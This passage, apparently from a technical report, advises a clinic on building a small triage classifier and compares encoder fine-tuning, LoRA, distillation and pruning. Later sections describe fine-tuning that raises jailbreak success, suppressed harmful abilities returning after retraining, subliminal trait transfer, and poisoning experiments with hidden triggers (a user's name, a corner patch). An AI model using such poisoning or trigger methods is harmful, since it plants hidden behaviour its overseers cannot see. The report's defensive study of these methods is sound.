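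The clinic needs enough urgent messages in its training set, and a random set of 500 messages would contain only two or three, far too few to learn from. If nurses label 500 urgent messages and several thousand ordinary ones, the training set will be in the size range where trained models did well in these studies. To check whether that is enough, the clinic can train on a quarter of the labels, then half, then all of them. If the score is still rising at the end, more labelling will probably help.

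### Where specialised training failed to help

Specialised training can also remove a skill that the task needs. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court cases. Each model received the facts of a case and had to write a reasoned verdict citing the relevant law. It could use a tool to search the statutes in force on the date of the decision. AI graders scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme. Claude Fable 5.1, a general model, scored highest, with 7.78.

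OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which its developers had trained on Thai legal text, scored 0.87, while its base model scored 1.45. The base model searched the statutes about three times per question, but after the legal training the new model never searched. The lack of searching doesn't explain the whole drop, because OpenThai 2.0 Legal still scored 1.92 against the base model's 2.78 when the researchers supplied the right sections of law. Of the five larger models that the researchers could compare with their bases, three scored lower with the search tool after training on Thai or legal text.

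One of the other two was GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which searched more often than its base model and scored 5.43, a gain of 0.63 points. It knew slightly less law from memory than its base model, so the training evidently improved how it searched and applied the law. Several smaller Thai models also never used the tool, but neither did the general model of the same size used as their reference, so specialisation wasn't the cause in their case. All the models ran with the same prompt, and some might do better with one written for them. These models specialise in a field and its language, whereas the clinic's sorter does one job and needs no tools.

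Weisser and Lukassen found a milder case of the same problem. Mammoth-1 is a version of Qwen3.5-27B that its developers fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers. On messages whose label depended on the company, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 96% for the original Qwen model. Training for quick decisions seems to have weakened its ability to work out who was leaving whom.

Past comparisons between specialized and general models have gone both ways. According to the systematic review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, Lehman and colleagues found that an encoder trained on clinical text and fine-tuned for each task beat the much larger GPT-3. In 2023 Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. GPT-4, a general model released the same month, beat it on most of the financial tests researchers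 used to compare them. Both general models are now obsolete, so neither result can settle a choice made today.

### Which design wins on which kind of task

The broadest comparison covers 46 test sets collected by Šuppa and Kopčan. Jev, given no examples, matched the published method on only four of the 38 test sets where that method had trained on the dataset's own labels, but on all eight of the others. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard tasks, so the exact proportions won't hold elsewhere, but access to the right labels clearly matters a great deal.

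A small model trained on thousands of labelled examples tends to beat a prompted general model when the labels follow conventions that their names don't explain. In the comparisons above, it usually led by three to nine points. On tasks with plain labels, such as whether a film review is favourable, the two scored within two points of each other. With only a few hundred examples, the general model can win by far more, especially if the answer depends on how the people in a message relate to one another. It also has a large advantage on tasks that require finding information and reasoning from it. On the Thai cases, the best general model beat the best specially trained model by 2.35 points out of ten.

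The trained models' measured leads are probably somewhat too large. None of these experiments compared an encoder fine-tuned on thousands of examples with a current frontier model using a prompt tuned for the task. A clinic that made that comparison might find a smaller gap, or none.

The small model can learn the nurses' conventions for what counts as "urgent" from examples, but recognizing some urgent messages requires understanding what is happening to whom, which favors the general model. With several hundred urgent examples, the two designs will probably score within a few points of each other, and either could be ahead. Even a small difference is worth measuring, since each percentage point of recall on urgent messages means 50 more of them caught or missed every year.

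## Choosing how to build the small model

How the developer builds the small model partly determines whether it can match a well-prompted general model. They can train it from scratch, fine-tune an encoder classifier, fine-tune an open-weight language model, distil a larger model into a smaller one, or prune a larger model and retrain what remains. All but the first method normally start with a model that someone else has trained on a huge amount of text. This saves most of the training work, but the finished model may keep abilities the clinic never asked for.

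### Training from scratch

To train a model from scratch, a developer sets every parameter to a small random number, and the model learns everything, including what words mean, from the training data. This is the clearest starting point for arguing that a model can only sort messages, because its weights contain nothing from earlier training.

The drawback of training from scratch is how much text it takes. If the clinic's messages average 50 tokens, a year of them comes to 50 million tokens. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, trained language models with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 4,000 times as much. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a model from random parameters only on examples from their target field. It scored nearly 0% because it never learned to produce basic language.

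A model that only sorts messages doesn't have to write, so it can work with less training. Basu and colleagues tested a word-frequency classifier trained from scratch on 570 labelled messages. But such a classifier only learns which words tend to appear in urgent messages, so it can't link "puffer" to "inhaler" unless the labelled messages show the connection.

### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

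Collecting more examples doesn't always solve the problem. Michaud and colleagues showed this with the artificial puzzle from the first section. Each puzzle is a string of 68 binary digits. The first four are switches, and each switch selects its own four of the other 64 digits. The network has to determine whether the selected digits contain an odd number of ones. The answer depends on four digits when one switch is on and on 16 when all four are on.

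None of the 40 networks that trained on the 16-digit puzzle alone learned it, but 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples, when the researchers mixed in the four-digit puzzles in equal proportion. The first layer probably works out the four easy answers and the second layer combines them, so the network never has to learn a rule about 16 digits directly. Only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer succeeded, and 16 of 40 did when the researchers widened that layer to match the larger network's parameter count.

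The puzzle is unusually hard to learn because a network that takes account of 15 of the 16 digits does no better than guessing, so it can't improve little by little. A classifier for patient messages can, since it already does better than chance once it has learned to notice "chest pain". Michaud and colleagues say that it isn't clear whether real tasks show effects as strong, and that in many fields developers train narrow models on data from that field alone. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

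Later work supports the idea that easy examples help with hard ones, though much of it also uses artificial tasks. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) concludes that models need simple examples to learn multi-step reasoning when training rewards only the final answer. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studied a minimal network that could already do each step but had to learn to chain the steps. A smooth range of difficulty let the network move from easier problems to slightly harder ones, but large gaps left it stuck for long periods.

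Mixing easy and hard examples isn't always enough. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), networks learned number sequences that followed different rules, with a tenth of the input hidden. Training on two rules together did not succeed within 1,200 passes through the data. Starting with one rule and adding the other later worked, although accuracy on the first rule dropped temporarily.

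Broad training also uses up a small model's limited capacity. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) had a tiny model memorise two phone books of 80,000 invented entries each. They first trained one model on both books, then made two copies and trained each on a different book. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When the books had half their entries or none in common and training time was short, accuracy peaked with 20% to 40% of the training shared, then fell because a single model couldn't hold both books.

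The same researchers divided ordinary web text into 16 subject areas and found that splitting helped only after a period of shared training. With a larger total budget, the best amount of shared training was larger but made up a smaller proportion of the budget. This fits both earlier results. Subjects share grammar and common vocabulary, which a model can learn once for all of them, while facts about one subject take up room in the model that another subject could use.

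DatologyAI's experiments support the same conclusion. Its researchers mixed 300 million tokens of specialist text from each of three fields (chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs) into general training, at up to 5% of the total, then fine-tuned on the same text. The resulting models predicted unseen text from the field better than models trained on the specialist text only during fine-tuning. On proofs, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a three-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned, though in chemistry the method closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes. DatologyAI sells data preparation for this kind of training, so it has an interest in the result. It estimates that the extra training cost pays for itself after about a trillion tokens of use, which would take the clinic 20,000 years at 50 million tokens a year.

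Learning a narrow skill therefore seems to require broad training only in the simpler skills it depends on. For the clinic's sorter, that skill is reading ordinary English, and the clinic can download a model that already has it.

### Fine-tuning an encoder classifier

*Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) describes a model with almost the design the clinic needs. It uses ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, to assign opinions to five classes. The software puts a special token at the start of each text, and the encoder turns that token into a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the whole text. The new final layer then calculates

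probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* is a grid of numbers with one row per label, *b* is a list of five numbers, and softmax converts the five scores into probabilities that add up to one. In ModernBERT-large, *h* has 1,024 numbers, so the new layer adds only 5,125 parameters. Training adjusts these and the encoder's parameters together.

The training program measures each error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If a nurse labelled a message urgent and the model gave that label a probability of 0.22, the error is 1.51, compared with 0.11 for a probability of 0.90. Training the opinion classifier took three passes through its data, 64 examples at a time. With the clinic's 20,000 messages, the same settings would mean about 940 small adjustments to the model, which should take minutes on one modern graphics processor.

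This route needs labels from nurses but no other data. Each run is short enough to repeat with several random seeds, which is worth doing because Šuppa and Kopčan found that fine-tuning was unstable on one of their 13 test configurations. On the other 12, the best encoder was nearly always RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large, so both are sensible candidates alongside ModernBERT.

The finished weights still contain most of what the encoder learned about language. Encoders of this type learn by filling in missing words and never learn to hold a conversation, so someone who retrained a stolen copy would get little help with writing software or planning an attack.

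### Fine-tuning an open-weight language model

A developer can also turn a language model that writes text into a classifier, either by training it to reply with the name of a label or by replacing its last layer with a five-label one like the encoder's. Adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of memory, so developers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of added parameters.

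Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers. LoRA replaces a grid *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank eight, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which the developer can save as a separate small file called an adapter.

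With few labels, this can work better than an encoder. In Šuppa and Kopčan's comparison, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA beat the best encoder on nine of the 13 configurations and lost on none. Training took about an hour per task on an H100, a data-centre processor, and used up to 56 gigabytes of its memory. The clinic would have to keep similar hardware available to run a model that size.

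Smaller language models have less of an advantage over encoders. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA and a classification layer scored 0.86 on one test, while PatentBERT, an encoder adapted to patent text, scored 0.854. Fine-tuning updated only 12 million parameters in the language model, compared with 346 million in PatentBERT, but encoders were much faster to train and run. According to *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), one pass of training took 0.6% as long for a small encoder as for Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA. The encoder's accuracy was 4% to 15% lower on tasks where users supply their own labels.

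LoRA also works on encoders, where it makes little difference to quality. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained an encoder to recognise unsafe prompts, 15 times with LoRA and 15 times by adjusting every parameter. After the researchers had chosen a suitable learning rate for each method (the learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters), accuracy was 84.5% with LoRA and 84.1% without. The better learning rate alone had raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points, so a clinic's developer would do better to spend time tuning the learning rate than choosing between the two methods.

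A model fine-tuned with LoRA still contains the whole general model, so anyone with the file can remove the adapter and use the original. Fine-tuning may also make the combined model easier to misuse. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary medical instructions, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 9% on one set and from 4.6% to 18.9% on another. With jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the share on the first set rose from 18% to 60%.

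Sasaki and colleagues then tried to remove everything except the medical ability. They had the model generate text and trained it to predict each next token of that text no better than chance, while continuing the medical training. Whenever the model's predictions were close to random, their software sent a fixed refusal. The model then complied with at most 0.2% of the harmful requests in any set, and its medical scores stayed close to those of the ordinary fine-tuned model. But further fine-tuning on 400 general-purpose examples brought the rate back to about 40%, so the method had mostly suppressed the abilities without erasing them.

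### Distilling a larger model

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the nurses' labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard method. The teacher gives each label *k* a raw score *z*ₖ, and the training program converts the scores into probabilities using a temperature *T*:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

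At *T* = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature spreads them out. As *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains, trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one label, which hides how they rank the others. The program converts the student's scores at the same temperature to get *q*ₖ, and the student's error on a message is

*L* = *α* *T*² Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ) − (1 − *α*) ln *s*

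The sum measures how far the student's spread-out probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they match. The last term is the ordinary error on the nurse's label, where *s* is the student's probability for that label at a temperature of one. The developer chooses *α* to balance learning from the teacher against learning from the nurse. Hinton and colleagues found that a small weight on the true label worked well. A higher temperature shrinks the teacher term's effect on training by a factor of roughly *T*², and multiplying the term by *T*² compensates for this.

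A patient wants an inhaler refilled after using it every hour since last night, and the nurse labels the request urgent. Suppose the teacher's raw scores are 6 for urgent, 4 for prescription, 1 for appointment and 0 for the other two labels. Partway through training, the student's score for urgent is only 3, and its other scores match the teacher's.

| Label | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 2 | Student, *T* = 2 |
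|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.872 | 0.645 | 0.289 |
| Prescription | 0.118 | 0.237 | 0.476 |
| Appointment | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.106 |
| Test result | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Other | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.064 |

The sum is 0.272, and multiplying by *T*² = 4 gives 1.09. The student's ordinary probability for urgent is 0.253, so the error on the nurse's label is 1.37. With *α* at 0.9, the total is 0.9 × 1.09 + 0.1 × 1.37, or about 1.12. Training reduces the total mainly by raising the student's score for urgent. It also teaches the student that this message looks somewhat like a prescription request, which the nurse's label doesn't show. After training, the student runs at a temperature of one.

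Many developers use "distillation" for the simpler method of training the student on the teacher's written answers. Here the teacher would write "urgent", and the student would treat that like a nurse's label. A message about crushing chest pain would get the same label, so the student wouldn't learn which message is closer to the borderline. This loss matters most when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher gives an urgent message probabilities of 0.55 for prescription and 0.45 for urgent, it writes "prescription", and the student learns that the message isn't urgent at all. Training on the probabilities would preserve most of the teacher's doubt, and the clinic's low threshold would still send such a message to a nurse.

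The teacher's written answers are easier to get than its probabilities, since any general model can supply them, and they can include an explanation for a nurse to check. The full method requires the teacher's probability for every label, so the developer must run an open-weight teacher or find a provider that returns probabilities. When the student also writes text, the usual method compares the two models token by token, so they need the same vocabulary.

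Either way, the clinic needs to run the teacher once over each of a large number of unlabelled messages, which it already has. It still needs nurses' labels for the final test. A student that starts from a downloaded model keeps much of what that model had learned. Distillation adds what the teacher's outputs convey about the clinic's messages, but it can also pass on unintended traits of the teacher.

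### Pruning a larger model and retraining it

Pruning removes parts of a trained model. The developer estimates how much each part matters to the task, deletes the parts that seem to matter least, and retrains the rest on task data. Michaud and colleagues estimated a part's importance by multiplying each of its parameters by the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in that parameter, and adding up the results. The total predicts roughly how much the error would change if the part were removed, without having to remove each part in turn.

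The first experiment compared pruning with distillation and training from scratch on images of handwritten digits, where the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones. The starting network had two layers of 1,200 neurons each, and the goal was to find smaller networks that were right at least 97% of the time. For a given size, pruning reached that accuracy with less training data than distillation or training from scratch. With fewer than 25 neurons, only pruning reached it consistently.

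The researchers then tried to prune Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight language model with about a billion parameters, into a smaller model that predicts Python code. They compared the pruned versions with models of various sizes trained from scratch and with models trained to imitate the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models made considerably smaller errors. The reported language-model experiments took up to 1,600 hours on A100s, an older data-centre processor, and the researchers say that all their attempts together may have taken more than 5,000.

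The comparison put distillation at a disadvantage, because the students started from random parameters while the pruned models kept part of what Llama had already learned. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which training the student on general text before distillation improved it substantially. Their result is good evidence for starting with a trained model, but it doesn't show that pruning beats distilling into a student that was also trained on general text.

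In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how much of pruning's advantage comes from this head start. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters and retrained it on 50 billion more. They also trained models of the same reduced shape from scratch. When they pruned by removing whole layers, the pruned model averaged 64.4% on eight general tests, compared with 60.7% for a model trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. But a model trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens averaged 66.2%.

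Removing individual parameters throughout the network worked better. One such method reached 68.1%, while training from scratch on the full 250 billion tokens reached 67.2%. But removing scattered parameters doesn't make a model run faster on most hardware. Pruning's advantage also shrank as the researchers removed more, and had nearly vanished when they removed 81%. An organisation that can download the large model for free pays only for the retraining, so the relevant comparison for it is the one at 50 billion tokens, where pruning clearly does better.

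### Why random pruning worked so well

Michaud and colleagues also compared removing the least important parts of a model with removing parts at random. They removed half the neurons from Llama-3.2-1B and a fifth of the channels that carry information between its layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model without its least important parts matched the original's error of about 1.3 on Python. A randomly pruned model reached 1.301. They conclude that Llama's ability to predict Python is spread across the network rather than contained in a separate set of "Python neurons".

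Another possibility is that their estimates of importance weren't very good. For neurons, the estimates correlated well with the effect of removing each one (0.80, where 1 is perfect), but for the channels between layers the correlation was only 0.05, so selecting channels by those estimates was close to selecting them at random. The researchers say that a more sophisticated method might be better at keeping some skills and removing others.

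In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They pruned models specialised in mathematics or programming by removing the neurons that were least active on the main task compared with general questions and conversation. The models consistently kept more of their ability at the task than they did after random pruning. When the researchers instead removed the 10% of neurons most specific to the task, the models lost that ability completely.

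Retraining probably explains much of the difference. Siam and colleagues seem to have compared selected and random pruning before any retraining. Michaud and colleagues found that careful selection also helped at first, but that the gap closed later. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) supports this reading. It found large differences between ways of choosing which parameters to remove, but once the researchers readjusted the remaining parameters, the differences faded as models got larger.

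Retraining doesn't restore everything, though. Siam and colleagues removed 35% of the neurons from the main processing layers of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its score on school-level problems fell from 94% to 58%, and fine-tuning with LoRA brought it back only to 74%. They used a small training set and did not try to maximize the recovery.

For safety, what a pruned model can still do outside its task matters more. Michaud and colleagues tested their language models only on Python, which they list as a limitation. Their puzzle networks give some reason for caution. They trained networks on two separate families of puzzles and pruned them to keep one. A little extra training often brought back some ability on the other, though this varied between networks. A training penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero solved the problem in these tiny networks, but nobody has shown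 that it does so in a language model.

*Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) uses a more selective method. For a Chinese medical model, it would remove only the neurons that matter for neither Chinese nor medicine. Whether such methods can produce a strong narrow model depends on how a general model's abilities are organized, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. If the abilities are a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the ones a task needs. If they all come from one general way of working things out, an equally strong narrow model may be hard to make.

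### The route for the clinic

The clinic should fine-tune an encoder with a few hundred million parameters on its nurses' labels. A downloaded encoder already processes ordinary English, and 20,000 labels, including several hundred for urgent messages, should be enough to train it on the clinic's rules. Training takes minutes, so the developer can try several encoders and learning rates and retrain whenever the nurses revise a definition. The model returns a probability for each label, which the clinic needs for its threshold. It is also much less useful than a chat model to anyone who wants to misuse it.

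The main risk is that an encoder will miss urgent messages that take some medical knowledge or reasoning to recognise. To check, the developer can fine-tune an open-weight language model of three to eight billion parameters on the same labels, which should take no more than a few hours on a rented processor. If the larger model catches clearly more urgent messages for the same number of nurse checks, the clinic should either use it directly or use it as a teacher for the encoder. As a teacher, it could produce probabilities for 100,000 old messages to train the encoder on, and nurses could read the messages where its predictions are least certain.

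Pruning would help the clinic little, because it is mainly a way to make a large model smaller and the clinic can download an encoder that is already small. Training from scratch makes sense only for the word-frequency classifier, which takes seconds to train and serves as a check on the other models. If it catches as many urgent messages as the encoder on a large test set, the clinic should choose it, because its weights contain little more than a list of words and how strongly each one points to each label.

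## Training on a larger model's outputs and what the small model inherits

An encoder trained on a general model's labels learns that model's mistakes along with its skill. In some experiments, student models have also picked up traits that nobody could see in the training data, though mostly under conditions the clinic can avoid.

### Labelling messages with a general model

The developer first sets aside the messages for the final test, and any others from the same patients, because follow-up messages often repeat earlier ones. They then draw 100,000 of the remaining messages at random, so the training set resembles what patients send. The general model labels each one using the clinic's best prompt, with its output restricted to the five labels.

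The developer then filters out automatic replies, duplicates and messages outside the specification. They can also have the teacher label every message twice, using two versions of the prompt. If the labels differ, a nurse should decide which is right. Deleting those messages would be quicker, but many of them are borderline cases, and the student would then learn only from easy ones.

Nurses should read every message that the teacher labelled urgent, since there will be relatively few. Checking the rest is harder because misses are rare. Suppose the teacher missed 50 of the 500 urgent messages. If nurses read a random 1,000 of the messages with other labels, there is a 60% chance that they will find none of the 50. They are more likely to find misses by searching where one is likely, for example among messages labelled "prescription" that mention breathing, and by looking up messages that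 staff escalated at the time.

For the test set, nurses should do all the labelling themselves without seeing the teacher's answers, because a suggested label might sway them.

### Random mistakes and blind spots

The pattern of a teacher's mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose two teachers each label 450 of the 500 urgent messages correctly. One misses 50 at random. The other misses the 50 requests for an inhaler refill from patients who are getting worse, labelling them all "prescription". The table is for an ideal student that recognises each kind of message and learns how often the teacher calls it urgent.

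| | Teacher with random mistakes | Teacher with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages labelled correctly | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Urgent inhaler messages labelled correctly | about 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Student's urgent score for a new inhaler message of this kind | about 0.90 | about 0 |
| Urgent messages the student misses in a year | almost none | 500 |

Random mistakes largely cancel out, so the first student ends up better than its teacher. The second student has no example suggesting that these messages are urgent, and another million labels from the same teacher would repeat the mistake. Labelling each message twice wouldn't reveal it, because the teacher would give the same wrong answer both times. But if nurses found and relabelled ten of the 50, the ideal student's score would rise to about 0.20, above a threshold of 0.10.

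If the clinic tested these students against their teachers' labels, the worse student would score higher. The first student flags all 500 urgent messages, but 50 of those would count as false alarms. The second matches its teacher's label on every message, so it would get a perfect score.

Random mistakes on ordinary messages can still lead the student to flag too many of them. If a teacher labels 1% of ordinary messages urgent, the training set gains 995 false examples, and the student's urgent score for a typical ordinary message rises to about 0.01. That does no harm at a threshold of 0.10, but the clinic's ratio of 100 to one implies a threshold of 0.01, at which the software could send nurses nearly every message. The developer should therefore choose the threshold using messages that nurses have labelled.

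Real blind spots may be much larger than the one in the example. GPT-5.5 missed 112 of the 165 hazards in the test by Basu and colleagues, and a student model trained on its labels would probably miss many of the same kinds of hazards.

### What the providers allow

The clinic also needs permission to train on a commercial model's labels. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI bans business customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products. It makes an exception for models mainly intended to "categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially to others. The clinic's sorter fits this exception as long as the clinic doesn't share it. If the clinic gave the model to a neighbouring practice, it would have to argue that a five-label sorter doesn't compete with OpenAI's products. A small model that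 drafts replies to patients would fall outside the exception even if the clinic never shared it.

OpenAI has since issued a version of the agreement dated January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. The clinic should check that this version still includes the exception.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models, with no explicit exception for classifiers. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits training models that don't compete with Anthropic's own. A reposted copy of the article's opening is stricter and requires Anthropic's written permission for any model training. A narrow sorter is probably acceptable, but the clinic should get Anthropic's written confirmation. Google's Gemini API terms also forbid developing models that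 compete with the service, which a private sorter doesn't appear to do.

OpenAI also requires customers to sign a healthcare addendum before they send health information protected by American privacy law, and some of its services aren't designed for such data. Its *Service terms* (2026) state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The clinic can keep its messages in the building by running an open-weight teacher on its own machines, though it would still have to follow that model's licence.

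In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities and improve their own models. *License to Distill*, an article from the investment firm Variant, treats this as a claim that such distillation is illegal and examines whether it is. The dispute is about using outputs to build rival general models, which the providers' terms already restrict. It doesn't appear to have changed OpenAI's business agreement, since the version ConductAtlas captured in October was still dated January.

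### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a student model can inherit a teacher model's traits from data that doesn't mention them. In their main experiment, they instructed a general model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that referred to the trait or broke the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning. They called this effect subliminal learning and also found it when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour. It occurred reliably only when teacher and student started from the same base model.

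In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the number experiment and found that the effect held, but unevenly across the new traits, models and tasks they tried. One student trained on numbers from a teacher primed to favour Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Yet a simple classifier trained to tell biased number lists from ordinary ones barely beat guessing. The effect was generally weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. Some traits shifted in the opposite direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved elephants became less likely to name them.

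The trait transferred more strongly as the researchers cut the numbers from three digits to one, although they had expected a smaller set of possible answers to carry less of it. A short list of permitted outputs is therefore no protection by itself. However, each reply still held up to ten numbers, far more than the single label a classifier returns.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's behaviour when added to the activations. The researchers measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher's activations. Fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations in almost the same direction. When the researchers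 removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote its number lists, the student hardly picked up the trait. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, the student did pick it up.

The vector changes which animal the model names and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A copy of the same model can predict the teacher's numbers better by adopting the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. A different model represents concepts differently, so training on the numbers doesn't shift it the same way. This explanation also predicts which traits will pass on. For four of the 16 animals tested on one Qwen model, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences.

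A teacher may sometimes pass traits to a student that doesn't share its base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered questions on a wide range of subjects. In the paper's own experiments, selected preference data also produced effects that carried over to other models.

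A developer can reduce the effect by penalising the student during training for moving away from the base model's predictions. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then lowered it steadily to zero. In one experiment, teacher models with a favourite animal wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability that the student would name the animal by 3.32 percentage points, and the penalty cut this to 0.85. The students' mathematics scores still rose by 22.2 points, against 23.0 without the penalty. The penalty reduced Llama-3-8B's gain by more, 7.3 points. Rewording the prompts and freezing the model's early layers were less reliable, and applying the penalty late in training worked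 less well than applying it early.

### Poisoned examples that need clean ones

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting a problem in the teacher's data with good examples can make it worse. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A student trained on those lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered 72% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none otherwise. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

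The likely reason is that the number task and the name Michael always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task, which is absent from ordinary questions. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when a question mentions the name:

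*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, during training. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) leaves *L* at 0.03. The formula doesn't explain every result. One model learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

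Their experiment with a small image classifier is closer to the clinic's case. They took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner of each and labelled them all 7. They trained the classifier on these and on correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It then labelled 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%. On images without the patch, the classifier made this mistake at most 0.3% of the time, so ordinary testing would have missed it.

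A teacher's systematic errors could have the same structure by accident. For example, it might label breathing complaints "prescription" whenever they end with a line added by a pharmacy's app. If nurses then add correctly labelled breathing complaints that came by other routes, the encoder might learn to associate the line itself with "prescription" and mislabel a message about chest pain sent through the same app. This is an extrapolation, since Clarke and colleagues planted their errors deliberately and did not test a text encoder. They suggest removing or standardising source-identifying features before mixing data, but haven't tested whether that works.

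### What an encoder or a small chat model could inherit

The clinic's encoder is unlikely to learn subliminally from a commercial general model, because the two don't share a base model. It also can't answer in German or recommend a politician, so anything it inherits can appear only as a biased score for one of its five labels. The teacher's ordinary blind spots are a more serious danger. A teacher that plays down distress, or takes fluent English more seriously than broken English, would pass that bias on through its labels. Nurses can detect it by comparing those labels with their own.

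A small generative model has more ways to show an inherited trait, and some common ways of building one resemble the experiments. A developer might write a long prompt for an eight-billion-parameter model, record its answers and fine-tune a copy on them so that it no longer needs the prompt. The teacher and student would share a base model, and the developer would probably use LoRA. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank methods such as LoRA. Clarke and colleagues also found it when they trained every parameter, but in most of those runs it disappeared later in training. A pruned model retrained on its parent's outputs might be at risk too, because it keeps some of the parent's parameters.

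Researchers deliberately gave the teachers in these experiments strong traits, so the results don't show how strongly a student would inherit an ordinary teacher's milder tendencies. Choosing a student from a different model family is still an easy precaution.

### Checks before using the student

The clinic should test the model trained on the final mixture of data, even if each batch looked harmless by itself. These checks cover the main risks:

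1. Train a second encoder on the nurses' labels alone and run both encoders on several thousand new messages. Nurses should read the messages where only the second encoder gives a high urgent score, since these may reveal the teacher's blind spots.
2. Work out the share of urgent test messages caught for each kind of symptom and each route by which messages arrive. If 20 of the 200 urgent test messages are about breathing and the model misses 15, the overall figure could still be above 90%.
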